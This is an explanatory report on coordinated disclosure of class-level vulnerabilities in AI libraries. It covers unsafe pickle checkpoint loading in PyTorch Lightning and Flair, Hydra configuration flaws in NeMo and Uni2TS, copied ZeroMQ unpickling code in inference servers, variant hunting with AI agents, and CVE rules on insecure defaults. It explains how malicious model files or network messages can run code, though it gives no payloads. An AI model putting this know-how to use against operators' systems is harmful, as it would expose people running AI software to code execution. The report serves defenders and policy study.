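# Disclosing vulnerabilities in the default settings of open-source AI libraries

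## What is a class-level vulnerability, and why does ordinary disclosure practice not fit it?

PyTorch Lightning is an open-source library that AI researchers use to train neural networks, save them to files and load them again. If someone has hidden code in such a file, the library's ordinary "load model" call can run that code on the computer of whoever opens it. The US National Vulnerability Database has publicly listed the flaw since May 2026 (*CVE-2026-31221 Detail*, 2026). In December 2025, the open-source package index ecosyste.ms listed 9,165 code repositories that depend on the library (*pytorch-lightning*), and no one knows which of them open files from strangers.

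A class-level vulnerability is a flaw that recurs wherever people use a library with its default settings or programmers reuse the same unsafe pattern, so it is not confined to one product. Whoever finds one has to decide whom to tell, how much to publish and when. Security researchers customarily follow coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell the people who can fix the flaw and later tell the public. This is easiest when one company makes the product and knows its customers, which is rarely the case with an AI library.

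### What goes wrong when Lightning loads a file

A checkpoint is the saved state of an AI model. It holds the model's weights, which are the numbers it has learned, and often other program objects, such as training settings. Lightning, a library built on PyTorch, loads a checkpoint by passing the file to PyTorch's torch.load function. Turning stored or transmitted data back into program objects is called deserialization, and PyTorch long did it with pickle, a format that comes with Python. Python rebuilds the objects by carrying out the instructions in the pickle file, and whoever wrote the file chose those instructions. PyTorch's developers called this "inherently unsafe" in *BC-Breaking Change*, the notice announcing that they were abandoning it as the default.

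PyTorch also has a safer option, weights_only=True, which restricts what a file can rebuild, but Lightning's loading call did not switch it on. A default setting is how a library behaves when the user specifies nothing. Lightning users who specified nothing got the unsafe behaviour, and nothing in the call showed that a safer option existed.

Security specialists use "weakness" for a kind of mistake and "vulnerability" for a particular instance of it that an attacker can exploit. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue, numbers each kind of weakness, and the one in Lightning is CWE-502, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data". The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that helps reporters and software makers work together, defines vulnerabilities more broadly. Its guide, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, describes them as conditions or behaviours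 that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is a public entry with a unique number that identifies one vulnerability. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may assign the numbers. Many software makers are CNAs for their own products, but MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the CVE list, assigned the number for the Lightning flaw, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-31221* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws. A class-level vulnerability does not fit neatly into either the CVE or the CWE catalogue because it is broader than the single product that a CVE record usually describes and much narrower than CWE-502, which covers untrusted data in every kind of software.

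A maintainer is a person or team that decides what goes into an open-source project and releases it. An operator is a person or organisation that runs software built on the project. Upstream is the project that supplies code, and downstream is every project or operator that uses it, so PyTorch is upstream of Lightning, which is upstream of those 9,165 repositories. The reporter is the person who finds a flaw and tells others about it. Official guides mostly use "vendor" or "supplier" for the maintainer's role and "deployer" for the operator's.

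### The ordinary procedure

The most recent official account is *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency issued in July 2026 with their Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts.

Ordinary disclosure starts when the reporter privately sends the supplier a summary of the flaw, ideally with a proof of concept (a small demonstration that someone could exploit it). The supplier acknowledges the report within a stated time, such as the agencies' example of two to three business days. Its staff then check that the flaw is real and judge how serious it is.

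The supplier then prepares a fix. This is usually a corrected version, but the agencies also accept a mitigation, meaning any step that lowers the risk, such as a changed setting. They advise the supplier to show the fix to the reporter, who can confirm that it works. The supplier obtains a CVE number and writes an advisory, a public notice of which versions have the flaw and what users should do. A good advisory also includes the root cause, a severity score and any sign that attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

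The last step in disclosure is publication, usually on a date the reporter and supplier have agreed on. Operators then install the fix. Until publication, those who know of the flaw agree to keep it secret under an embargo. CISA and its partners are wary of long embargoes, because an attacker may find the same flaw independently, and of embargoes with many participants, because any of them can leak it. If the supplier does not respond, or if many suppliers share the flaw, a coordinator such as CERT/CC or CISA can act as an intermediary.

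CERT/CC sums up the disclosure process in two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: "What actions should I take in response to this knowledge?" and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" CERT/CC considers the process over when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody".

### From Bugtraq to coordinated disclosure

In the nineteenth century, locksmiths disagreed over whether the public should learn how locks fail. The debate over disclosure took its modern form in computer security on 5 November 1993, when Scott Chasin founded the mailing list Bugtraq because he was frustrated with existing channels, particularly CERT. Subscribers published flaws there whether or not the vendor had responded. Elias Levy, who moderated the list from 1996 to 2001, later explained that vendors at the time were not making patches at all. By February 2000, Bugtraq had more than 40,000 subscribers.

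The practice of publishing a flaw's details to everyone as early as possible became known as full disclosure. Supporters argued that attackers might already know of the flaw, that administrators could not protect themselves against a flaw they didn't know about, and that public embarrassment pushed vendors to fix flaws. Opponents answered that publishing the details helped even unskilled attackers, when most users could do nothing with them until a patch existed. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, made the opponents' case in an essay against what he called "information anarchy", and the alternative came to be called "responsible disclosure".

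Many people disliked the name "responsible disclosure". The word "responsible" is too vague, as CERT/CC complained in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, and it draws attention away from solving the problem and toward who is good or bad. Vendors call it irresponsible to publish before a patch exists, and finders call it irresponsible to take so long to patch. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* presents this quarrel as a short dialogue. Microsoft itself later asked people to drop the word. "Coordinated disclosure" refers to the same procedure without judging anyone's conduct.

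The settlement combines elements of each camp's position. As CERT/CC describes it, vendors hear first, but a reporter may publish if the vendor stays silent until the proposed period ends. Some people still consider the question open. The Bugtraq mailing list went quiet in early 2021, and when new owners revived it in August 2026, Jeff Moss, founder of the hacker conference DEF CON, welcomed it back with a post that again raised the choice between full and coordinated disclosure.

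### Where the procedure stops fitting

CERT/CC's two questions also apply to a class-level vulnerability, but the answers do not eventually become "nothing" and "nobody". Reaching those answers depends on having one vendor, one fix, an identifiable set of users, and a patch that resolves the problem.

The Lightning case began in the usual way. Kasimir Schulz of the security company HiddenLayer found five places where the library loaded files unsafely, and Lightning AI, the company behind the library, received notice on 10 April 2024. CERT/CC's *Multiple deserialization vulnerabilities in PyTorch Lightning 2.4.0 and earlier versions* (2025) came out almost a year later, on 3 April 2025, with no statement from the company and no corrected version to recommend. It offered only mitigations: checking where files come from, opening doubtful ones in an isolated environment, analysing them before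 loading, and switching on weights_only for files that hold model weights.

Any vendor can fail to answer, so the silence alone proves little about class-level flaws. But a prompt reply would have fixed only Lightning's code, while the old default belonged to PyTorch and other projects loaded checkpoints in the same careless way. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025), on Lightning, was followed in February 2026 by one on Flair, another open-source library, whose method for loading a language model also calls torch.load unsafely. Girnus (2025), in *CVE-2025-23298*, described unsafe checkpoint loading in NVIDIA's Merlin Transformers4Rec, and Checkmarx's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data* records it in the training code of Hugging Face's Transformers library. Specialists call such a flaw a variant because it has the same trigger as a known one but sits in a different project or module.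 The four projects have separate maintainers and CVE numbers, and no team could have repaired the others' code.

Official guidance partly recognises the difficulty. CISA and its partners tell suppliers to look for other examples of the same class after fixing one, but a supplier can do that only in its own products. CERT/CC has a chapter on cases with many parties, because developers now assemble products from other people's components, and it warns that one-to-one messages scale badly as the number of parties grows. That advice helps a coordinator who already has a list of the parties, but when anyone may have written the pattern into any project, somebody has to compile that list first.

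A single fix at the source may not make the list unnecessary. PyTorch's developers made the safe mode the default from version 2.6, after warnings that began with version 2.4. Lightning still needed its own change, which its maintainers merged on 7 November 2025. matsumotosan (2025), who wrote the change, had considered three designs, and the hard part was how to resume training from a checkpoint. The resulting release, Lightning 2.6.0, leaves the choice of mode to PyTorch.

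The safety of one line of code now depends on the versions of both Lightning and PyTorch. In Lightning 2.6.0, the plain call uses the safe mode with a recent PyTorch but falls back on the old, unsafe default with versions before 2.6. OSV lists every Lightning release from 0.0.1 to 2.6.0 as affected, which is right for users with the older PyTorch but misleading for those with a recent one. Checkmarx describes the same dependence in Transformers, where the flaw applies only with PyTorch versions below 2.6. In such cases, an advisory that names only one product and one range of versions will misinform some readers.

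A company that sells software can write to its customers, but anyone can download an open-source library without leaving a name. For Lightning, besides the repositories, ecosyste.ms counted 574 dependent packages and about 10.5 million downloads in a month. These figures give a sense of scale but no way to contact users. Automated systems download packages repeatedly, so the download figure is nowhere near a count of people, and the index of public packages leaves out companies' private code. With what CERT/CC calls operational or instance vulnerabilities, such as a misconfigured router or a faulty website, the reporter can often write directly to the organisation that runs the affected system. Someone who finds an unsafe default can describe the kind of system that is exposed but may be unable to name a single one. This also undermines the embargo, because warning thousands of unknown operators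 before publication would itself make the vulnerability public.

Three weeks after Lightning merged the safer default, downstream developers were switching it off. The page for matsumotosan's change links to several such edits from 28 November 2025, including one in anemoi-core, a project of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose developers noted that they now had to specify weights_only=False when loading. That may be sensible for a team that opens only files it made itself. But anyone who uses the same code to load a stranger's file gets the old behaviour, and checking version numbers would not reveal this.

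In July 2026 another flaw in the same loading call became public. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-58659 Detail*, Lightning imported a module named in the checkpoint's stored settings, so a malicious file could run code even with weights_only switched on. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58659* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity at 8.4 out of 10 and lists versions up to 2.6.5 as vulnerable. A later code change fixed the flaw, but until then an operator who had upgraded and turned on the recommended setting was still exposed to hostile checkpoints. CERT/CC's 2025 advice to check where a file comes from and open doubtful ones in isolation gave better protection than the setting.

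### Five routes to a class-level flaw

A flaw can become class-level in at least five ways, and how it spread largely determines who can fix it. One library can be involved in more than one of these ways.

1. An unsafe default in one library: every project that makes the plain call inherits it, as with torch.load before PyTorch 2.6.
2. A risky function in a shared dependency: many libraries pass untrusted data to the same helper, such as Hydra, a configuration tool that Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in almost 50 of the libraries behind models on Hugging Face.
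3. Copied code: developers carry a file from one project into another with the flaw still in it, as Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* documents for the servers that run AI models.
4. The same pattern written independently: programmers who never saw each other's work reach for the same convenient and unsafe tool, as many have with pickle.
5. A protocol's design: the agreed rules by which programs exchange data lack a safeguard, so software that follows them faithfully lacks it too, as with the weakness in the internet's Domain Name System that Dan Kaminsky found in 2008.

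## How does one unsafe default come to affect many AI projects?

AI developers call the same libraries, copy files from each other's projects and load models that strangers have published, so one careless choice can end up in software from many organisations. In several of the best-documented cases, that choice was to use pickle, the Python format behind the unsafe checkpoints in Lightning.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

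JSON, a common text format for data, can hold numbers, text and lists, and the program that reads a JSON file decides what to do with them. A pickle file is closer to a small program. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple "pickle machine" in Python that carries out the file's instructions in order while keeping a stack of working values. Some instructions put a number or a piece of text on the stack. Others import a callable (a function or class that Python can run) and run it with values from the stack. When the instructions end, Python returns the value on top of the stack as the loaded object.

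Pickle needs this ability because it can save almost any Python object, including objects of classes that the programmer defined. For such an object, the file contains the names of the class and the module that defines it, not the code itself, and Python looks these up on the computer that opens the file. The author of a class can also name a function for Python to call when it restores an object, for example one that reads weights from disk. But ordinary pickle loading does not check that a named function has anything to do with restoring a model. Whoever writes the file can name one that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call it while the file is still loading, before anyone can inspect the loaded object.

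The Python documentation's *pickle* page has a prominent warning that the module "is not secure" and that users should open only data they trust. It recommends JSON for data from untrusted sources, because reading JSON does not in itself let anyone run code. But by default, JSON can store only a few basic types and no custom classes. According to Kellas and colleagues, people have been publicising the danger of pickle since 2011, well before most of today's AI libraries existed.

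### Why AI research code came to depend on pickle

Python is the main language of AI research, and it includes pickle, which in most cases lets a programmer save an object without writing extra code. That suits researchers, who often want to store a half-trained model with all its settings and resume training the next day. PyTorch's file format is a container with pickle files inside, and scikit-learn, an older machine-learning library, also uses pickle, as Unit 42 points out. Opening a pickle file is reasonable when you made it yourself. But once the main libraries saved models this way, sharing a model meant sharing a pickle file, and users began to open other people's files with the same call they used for their own.

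Safer formats than pickle have existed for some years. Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest public site for sharing models, released safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file holds a model's weights and a small amount of descriptive text, with no instructions for a computer to run. Kellas and colleagues studied how far such formats had displaced pickle in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025 there were 16,661 such repositories, and about 44.9% contained a pickle model. People were downloading the repositories that offered only pickle models more than 400 million times a month. Developers who converted a model to safetensors often left the old pickle file beside it.

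*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, with pickle models in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories, or 9.3%. It counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier study counted popular repositories of any age, so the difference between the two figures does not measure a decline. The lower figure does suggest that people who publish new models now mostly choose other formats. But the most popular pickle model in the newer sample came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

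Existing models also make it hard to disable pickle's dangerous features. PyTorch's safe mode, now its default, permits only a short list of callables. Kellas and colleagues compared that list with the callables models use and found that 219 of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories (15.4%) had at least one model that the safe mode could not load. Many of the blocked callables came from reputable libraries such as NumPy, which most scientific Python code uses.

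If a library's models use callables that aren't on the list, its maintainers can redesign the model format, ask users to approve each callable, or turn off the safe mode. Flair's maintainers turned it off. One of Flair's models, which identifies names in English text, has been downloaded more than a million times. Anyone who loads it in the documented way does so with the safe mode off, whatever PyTorch's default is.

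Hugging Face scans pickle files and warns users about suspicious ones, but its scanner, PickleScan, raises so many false alarms that users have little reason to take the warnings seriously. Qin and colleagues found that it flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, about a quarter.

### Hydra: the danger moves from the weights to the settings

To load a model, a program needs the model's weights and information about how its parts fit together. The safer formats keep that information in a separate description. Many libraries read the description with Hydra, a configuration tool that Meta maintains. In January 2026, Unit 42 reported that three of these libraries used Hydra in a way that let a model's author run code on the user's computer.

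The cause was a Hydra function named "instantiate". It reads a configuration that specifies what to create and with which values, so developers can swap one version of a component for another without rewriting their program. But the function accepts the name of any callable, which the libraries' developers seem to have overlooked. They used it only to create their own classes with simple values, but they took the names from files that came with the model, so whoever wrote those files could choose what ran. Pickle gives whoever writes a file much the same power, so the developers had reintroduced that problem through the settings.

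NeMo, NVIDIA's framework for building AI models, was the most widely used of the three libraries. A NeMo file is an archive that contains the model's weights and a settings file. PyTorch's safe mode should have stopped any code hidden in the weights, but NeMo passed the settings to Hydra without checking them, before it began to set up the model. Unit 42 believes the flaw had been there since at least 2020. By January 2026, Hugging Face had over 700 models in NeMo's format, from many developers.

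Uni2TS, a Salesforce library for forecasting from data such as sales or temperatures over time, worked only with safetensors files. Like many projects, it kept its settings in a separate JSON file. Hugging Face's helper library normally handles such JSON files safely because it accepts plain values and passes them to classes that its developers chose in advance. But a little-used option lets a project supply its own function for decoding a particular setting, and Salesforce's developers supplied one that called Hydra. People had downloaded the affected models hundreds of thousands of times.

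The third library was FlexTok, which researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL wrote for processing images. It too worked only with safetensors, but it could read its settings from the descriptive text inside the safetensors file. An attacker could have put the dangerous instruction in that text, even though the format was designed to keep such instructions out. Safetensors worked as designed, because it only stores the text, but FlexTok would then run the instruction. The EPFL laboratory's own FlexTok models had tens of thousands of downloads, but no other models on Hugging Face appeared to use the library.

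Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, notified everyone concerned in April 2025. FlexTok's researchers changed their code in June, Salesforce released a fix for Uni2TS on 31 July, and NVIDIA fixed NeMo in version 2.3.2. All three fixes restrict what the settings may name. The NeMo flaw is CVE-2025-23304 and the Uni2TS flaw is CVE-2026-22584, both rated "High" severity. The "2026" in the second number suggests that Salesforce's users had no public record of the flaw until months after the fix.

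As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious model that used any of these flaws. This is somewhat reassuring, particularly because Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells a product that looks for such models and would have had good reason to publicise one. But other people had little chance of noticing an attack. Hugging Face did not flag files in these formats as potentially unsafe or make their metadata easy to inspect, and the three libraries' documentation had not told users to load only files from people they trusted.

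It is harder to say how many other libraries have the same problem. Unit 42 says only that almost 50 of the more than 100 libraries it counted in October 2025 used Hydra "in some manner". Some of these may use it only on settings that ship with the library, which an outsider cannot alter. All of them are worth checking, but Unit 42 reported vulnerabilities in only three.

### ShadowMQ: developers copy the flaw

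In November 2025, Oligo Security grouped a set of flaws in inference servers, the programs that run a trained model and answer requests to it, under the name ShadowMQ. An attacker could exploit these flaws without waiting for somebody to open a malicious model file. Large models often need several processes or machines, which have to exchange messages. Many projects send these messages with ZeroMQ, a fast messaging library that Python programmers use through the pyzmq package.

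Pyzmq has a convenience function that receives a message and immediately unpickles it. This is harmless if only trusted programs can send messages, but the affected servers accepted them over network connections without authenticating the sender. Anyone who could reach such a connection could send a pickle containing code that the server would run.

Oligo's researchers first noticed this in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models, and told Meta on 29 September 2024. Meta released version 0.0.41, which replaced pickle with JSON to correct the flaw, on 10 October and issued CVE-2024-50050 two weeks later, according to Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050*. Meta rated the flaw's severity 6.3 out of 10, while the security company Snyk rated it 9.3.

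Pyzmq's maintainer agreed that the function was unsafe with data from strangers, but did not accept that pyzmq was at fault. Pickle itself had the same limitation, and Meta's developers had chosen to use the function on an open connection. The maintainer added a clear warning to the documentation and rewrote the examples so that programs sign the data they exchange. These changes help programmers who read the documentation afterwards, but they don't fix code that already calls the function, and other projects had plenty of such code.

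Oligo Security later found nearly identical code in the widely used open-source inference servers vLLM and SGLang, as well as in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. Developers had clearly copied some of it. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The researchers argue that AI projects compete on speed, so developers adopt a rival's fast design and copy the flaw with it, rather than doing so out of carelessness. They add that AI coding tools tend to reproduce common examples, safe or not.

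The copying that Oligo's researchers document runs from vLLM to SGLang and then to Modular. They first saw the pattern in Llama Stack, but The Hacker News went further than the evidence when it described the Llama Stack flaw as the root cause of the others. vLLM is older than Llama Stack, which Meta introduced in July 2024. Microsoft's repository for Sarathi-Serve dates from November 2023, according to ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* listing, and SourcePulse's *sarathi-serve by microsoft* notes that Sarathi-Serve was based on vLLM. Some of the other projects may have chosen the same convenient function independently.

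Whatever the route, Meta's quick repair protected only Llama Stack, and each of the other projects had to deal with the flaw separately.

NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025), published on 29 April 2025, described an unsafe deserialization flaw in TensorRT-LLM, CVE-2025-23254, that affected every version before 0.18.2. NVIDIA added a check that a message comes from someone who holds a shared secret key. A year later, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33255* (2026) recorded another unsafe deserialization flaw in a different server component of the same product, affecting versions before 1.2.

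vLLM's maintainers decided not to fix the flaw, according to their description on NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail* page, although Oligo Security lists it as fixed in May 2025. The unsafe code was in vLLM's old engine, V0, which had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and fixing it would have required extensive changes. The flaw affected only operators who spread a model over several machines in a particular way, and the maintainers advised them to use a secure network. The maintainers have since deleted V0, which removes the flaw from recent versions, but operators who stayed on an old version with V0 switched on never received a fix.

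Modular replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format that carries no instructions. Oligo Security dates the patch to June 2025, and the public advisory, OSV's *GHSA-7xcv-9j6c-2fmc* (2025), followed in November. The advisory applies only to versions before 25.6 with one experimental feature switched on, so most users of the default configuration were never exposed.

Sarathi-Serve had no patch when Oligo's report came out, and no later source shows a fix. Microsoft's *Sarathi-Serve* page describes the software as "a research prototype". According to ecosyste.ms, nobody pushed new code to the repository between 8 January 2026 and late October. Often nobody is responsible for answering security reports about research code like this, yet it stays online for others to run or copy. Other users had made 68 forks (separate copies) of Sarathi-Serve, which would not automatically receive a later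 fix.

SGLang has had the most trouble. Oligo Security considered its first fixes incomplete. In March 2026 CERT/CC announced three more pickle flaws in SGLang, two of them in code that receives ZeroMQ messages, and the maintainers corrected all three in version 0.5.10. In May Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang* reported more flaws (RCE is remote code execution, in which an attacker can run code from elsewhere on the network). One of these depended on an unusual mismatch between SGLang's default setting and its official installation guide. By default, SGLang accepted connections only from the same computer, which was safe, but every serving example in the guide opened the server to the network.

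The most recent case is CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (16 July 2026). An attacker can exploit the flaw, CVE-2026-14890, only if they can reach the service and the operator has turned on a backup system for very large models. CERT/CC had received no reply from the maintainers and knew of no patch. The maintainers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack across the project, but pickle was still on by default for internal messages, though an operator could turn it off with one setting.

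The pattern also appears outside Oligo's list. OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* describes a server in ktransformers, another tool for running large models, that unpickled ZeroMQ messages from anyone who could connect. The ktransformers developers have fixed the flaw. It is unclear from the record whether they had copied the code or written it themselves.

The number of running systems this put at risk is uncertain. Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet and said that some clearly belonged to inference servers in production. But ZeroMQ has many other uses, and the program behind an open connection may not unpickle the data it receives. Oligo also sells a product for detecting this kind of attack. Its evidence about the code, which readers can easily check in public repositories and CVE records, is much stronger than its evidence about exposure.

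### Searching for variants across AI projects

Security companies picked out Hydra and ShadowMQ because they were striking cases. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) were more systematic in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*. They collected 688 GitHub repositories of "AI infra", their term for reusable software for training models, running them, connecting them to data or building agents. Separately, they gathered vulnerabilities in such software that were publicly disclosed from January 2024 onwards. Removing duplicates left 251, of which 232 had enough detail to show how someone could trigger them.

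Their definition of a variant starts from a known flaw and traces the path from the source, where an attacker's data enters the program, to the sink, where the program does something dangerous with it. A flaw in other code is a variant if its source and sink are of the same types and the path between them preserves what triggers the known flaw, even if the code along the path is entirely different. Sharing a broad category such as CWE-502 is not enough to make two bugs variants, and the definition covers bugs that a search for copied code would miss.

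In one of their examples, LLaMA-Factory, a popular tool for adapting existing models, let users supply the location of an adapter (a small file of extra weights) and then loaded the file with PyTorch's torch.load in its unsafe mode. This flaw was already public as CVE-2025-53002. Ms-swift, a separate project with a similar purpose, had a variant of it. Ms-swift also loaded a file from a user-supplied location in the same unsafe way, but it first built a command and started a new process. A tool that follows calls from one function to the next would be unable to trace the path past the new process.

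Among the 232 flaws, the researchers looked for combinations of function and type of flaw that recurred across projects. The strongest were these:

| Recurring pattern | Flaws | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that exhaust a model server's resources | 16 | 4 |
| Ways around access controls | 13 | 4 |
| Servers that fetch any web address an attacker supplies | 11 | 7 |
| Unsafe deserialization when loading a model | 9 | 5 |

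Pickle-style loading is one of several recurring problems, and by this count it is not the largest. The third pattern spread furthest, and it is dangerous because the server may be able to reach internal systems that the attacker cannot. The four patterns account for 49 of the 232 flaws, about a fifth.

The researchers also compared seven frameworks for training models to see why variants might be common. Six could save and resume from checkpoints, and six worked with vLLM. Projects that need the same features have the same opportunities for mistakes. This comparison is fairly rough, because the team identified features mainly from file and folder names and did not check whether the code behaved alike.

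The researchers then built InfraScope, a tool that takes a known flaw and searches other projects for variants. Its three AI agents run on the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. The first agent works out what triggers the known flaw and maps the target project by function, such as "model loading" or "user interface". The second reads the code, starting with the parts that do the same job as the faulty part of the original project, then the parts connected to them. The third checks each suspected flaw against the code and, where it safely can, tries a proof of concept in an isolated environment.

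The researchers gave InfraScope eight known flaws and 20 target repositories. It reported 31 suspected variants, and the researchers judged 24 to be real. Twelve of these resembled the LLaMA-Factory flaw and were in three other projects: ms-swift, BentoML and Megatron-Bridge. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, found 25 real flaws from the same starting material, but it also raised 39 false alarms and processed more than seven times as much text as InfraScope. Vulnhalla, which combines conventional code analysis with a language model, found 10 real flaws and raised 16 false alarms.

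InfraScope found about 35% of the 69 flaws that the three tools together turned up and the researchers accepted as real. This figure overstates its coverage, because the total leaves out any flaw that all three tools missed. Many of InfraScope's misses came from the researchers' limit of three rounds of inspection per repository. In GPT-SoVITS, a voice-generation project that accounted for the most misses, they found some flaws only when they extended the search to an eighth round, at about three times the cost.

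Dong and colleagues say they found more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities, including those from a separate search of OpenClaw, an AI agent project. Maintainers had acknowledged 11 by the time of publication, and four had CVE numbers. This is good evidence that variants exist and that a published flaw can lead to new ones elsewhere.

The study is poor evidence of how common these flaws are. The team did not search the 688 repositories for flaws, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of AI projects has one. The 251 known vulnerabilities all came from 18 projects. Those projects may have unusually careless developers, or they may be the ones that researchers examine most and whose maintainers publish advisories. The 20 test repositories were not a random sample either. The researchers wanted popular or well-maintained projects that resembled others with known flaws, which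 is sensible for testing a tool that looks for variants but tends to raise the number it finds. The tool's many misses lower that number, and there is no good basis for deciding which effect is larger.

Dong and colleagues rejected most of the seven false alarms for a different reason: the person supplying the input was already entitled to run code there. In IsaacSim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, InfraScope flagged a notebook feature designed to run whatever code the user types in. In NVIDIA's Model-Optimizer, it flagged the loading of checkpoints that the operator, not an outsider, would normally choose. In both cases, the tool had correctly found places where a program would run code from its input.

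## When does an unsafe default count as a vulnerability?

A program that runs code from its input may be doing what its users want, as InfraScope's false alarms showed. Whether an unsafe default is a vulnerability depends on who can supply the input and what users have reason to expect, and people can disagree about both. In practice, a CNA usually decides, because someone asks it for a CVE number. Operators' scanning tools look for known CVE numbers, so operators can easily overlook a flaw without one, even after its finder has published it.

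The disagreement predates most of today's AI libraries. In June 2013, Kurt Seifried asked on an open-source security mailing list whether a common configuration should get a CVE number once people no longer consider it safe. His examples included software that ships with every service turned on or accepts anonymous uploads. Weimer (2013), in *Thoughts on a vuln/CVE?*, replied for Red Hat's security team, "We definitely do." Later that day, another subscriber, Tim (2013), called it "a big grey area".

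The CWE catalogue has an entry for unsafe defaults, CWE-1188. According to GCVE's *Initialization of a Resource with an Insecure Default*, a page in a public vulnerability database, it covers insecure defaults that the installer, administrator or maintainer is supposed to change. The database lists 502 vulnerabilities under it, but that count is a poor measure of how common unsafe defaults are. The definition fits a factory password better than a loading function whose users don't know there is anything to change. People who file records also tend to classify flaws by what goes wrong, which is why Lightning's unsafe default is recorded as CWE-502.

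### The old rule and the "element of surprise"

All CNAs follow the rules of the CVE Program, the international program that maintains the CVE list. In these rules, "must" marks an obligation, "should" a recommendation and "may" an option. The rule on defaults used to be one sentence: "Insecure default configuration settings SHOULD be determined to be Vulnerabilities."

Critics objected to the rule in a public discussion, issue 29 in the CVE Program's cve-documents repository. They argued that CNAs found it hard to apply because "insecure" is subjective and its meaning shifts with time, context and the person using the word. Some also feared that suppliers would make worse design choices just to avoid a CVE number, or would see the numbers as nitpicking about decisions made for functional reasons. The counterarguments were that CNAs had already assigned many numbers to insecure defaults,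 and that the programme could never avoid subjective judgements altogether. The rule was also only a recommendation, and anyone who disagreed with a decision could dispute it.

The programme's working group repeatedly raised the "element of surprise", the idea that a default is probably a vulnerability if it would surprise people. It is probably not one if people know it well and its documentation has described the security consequences clearly and consistently. One draft based the whole rule on surprise and left open whether to drop the word "insecure". An optional addition would have advised CNAs against treating well-documented, widely known open defaults as vulnerabilities.

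The CVE Board adopted only part of this. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), version 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. Rule 4.1.3 keeps the word "insecure" and the original recommendation, but warns that these decisions can be complicated and may lead to more disputes than others. Surprise is now one consideration among several, and CNAs "may" apply the exception for well-known defaults, whereas the draft said they "should".

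### The six sub-rules

Rule 4.1.3.1 requires CNAs to make reasonable efforts to understand the default settings. They should consider the documentation, what people generally know and how they commonly use the product. Common use matters in a case like SGLang's, where the default was safe but the serving examples in the installation guide were not, so a CNA that looked only at the default value would miss the danger.

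Under rule 4.1.3.2, CNAs should count a default as a vulnerability if it makes the software behave in ways that are surprising, unexpected or poorly documented from a security standpoint. Lightning's old loading call fits this description well because it gave users no hint of the danger.

Rule 4.1.3.3 makes the same recommendation for defaults that "enable direct exploitation", but does not define "direct". A server that unpickles messages from anyone who can connect surely qualifies. A function that runs hidden code when someone opens a malicious file is harder to classify, because the attacker must first get a person to open the file, though the attack needs nothing further after that.

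As an exception, Rule 4.1.3.4 allows a CNA to decide that a default is not a vulnerability if it is both consistently well documented and widely known. The danger of pickle easily meets both conditions, given the warning in Python's documentation and years of publicity. But many people who know that pickle is unsafe don't know that a particular library uses it whenever they load a model. The CNA has to decide which of these facts must be widely known, and maintainers and reporters will probably disagree.

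Under Rule 4.1.3.5, if an authorised user changes a default in a well-documented or commonly understood way, CNAs should not treat the result as a vulnerability. So the weather centre's developers did not create a flaw in Lightning when they set weights_only=False in their own project, though they could create one in their own software if it later loads files from strangers.

Under Rule 4.1.3.6, CNAs should agree with a supplier who decides that an insecure default is a vulnerability, or who changes a default to address one. Rule 4.1.1 gives the same weight to a supplier's admission of any other kind of vulnerability. Neither rule calls for CNAs to agree with a supplier who denies that a vulnerability exists.

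Maintainers could be discouraged from improving a default if a CNA may treat the change as an admission that the old default was a vulnerability. The reason for such a change can be hard to interpret. For example, PyTorch's developers openly called the old default unsafe when they replaced it, but they may have seen the change as making a risky feature harder to misuse rather than as fixing a vulnerability.

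Two sub-rules conflict when a default is both well documented and directly exploitable. The recommendation to count exploitable defaults as vulnerabilities is stronger than the permission to exclude well-documented ones. If a CNA still cannot decide after an honest effort, rule 4.4.3 advises it to assign a CVE ID so that people have a common name for the problem.

Two other general rules apply to AI libraries. CNAs may treat a practice as a new vulnerability when circumstances have changed, for example when faster computers make an old form of encryption breakable. Seifried asked about a similar situation in 2013, and the rule fits the history of pickle in AI research. CNAs also must not base their decision to assign a number solely on whether a product is AI.

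### One number or many?

A class-level flaw raises a further problem, which is how many CVE numbers it should get. Rules 4.2.13 and 4.2.14 deal with flaws that affect several products:

| Situation | CVE numbers |
|---|---|
| The products share the vulnerable code | One for all of them |
| The products have the same flaw but share no vulnerable code | One each |
| The products use another product's function or specification, and a secure way to use it exists | One for each known vulnerable implementation |
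| The products use another product's function or specification, and no secure way to use it exists | One for all of them |
| The CNA is unsure whether the code is shared or a secure way exists | One each |

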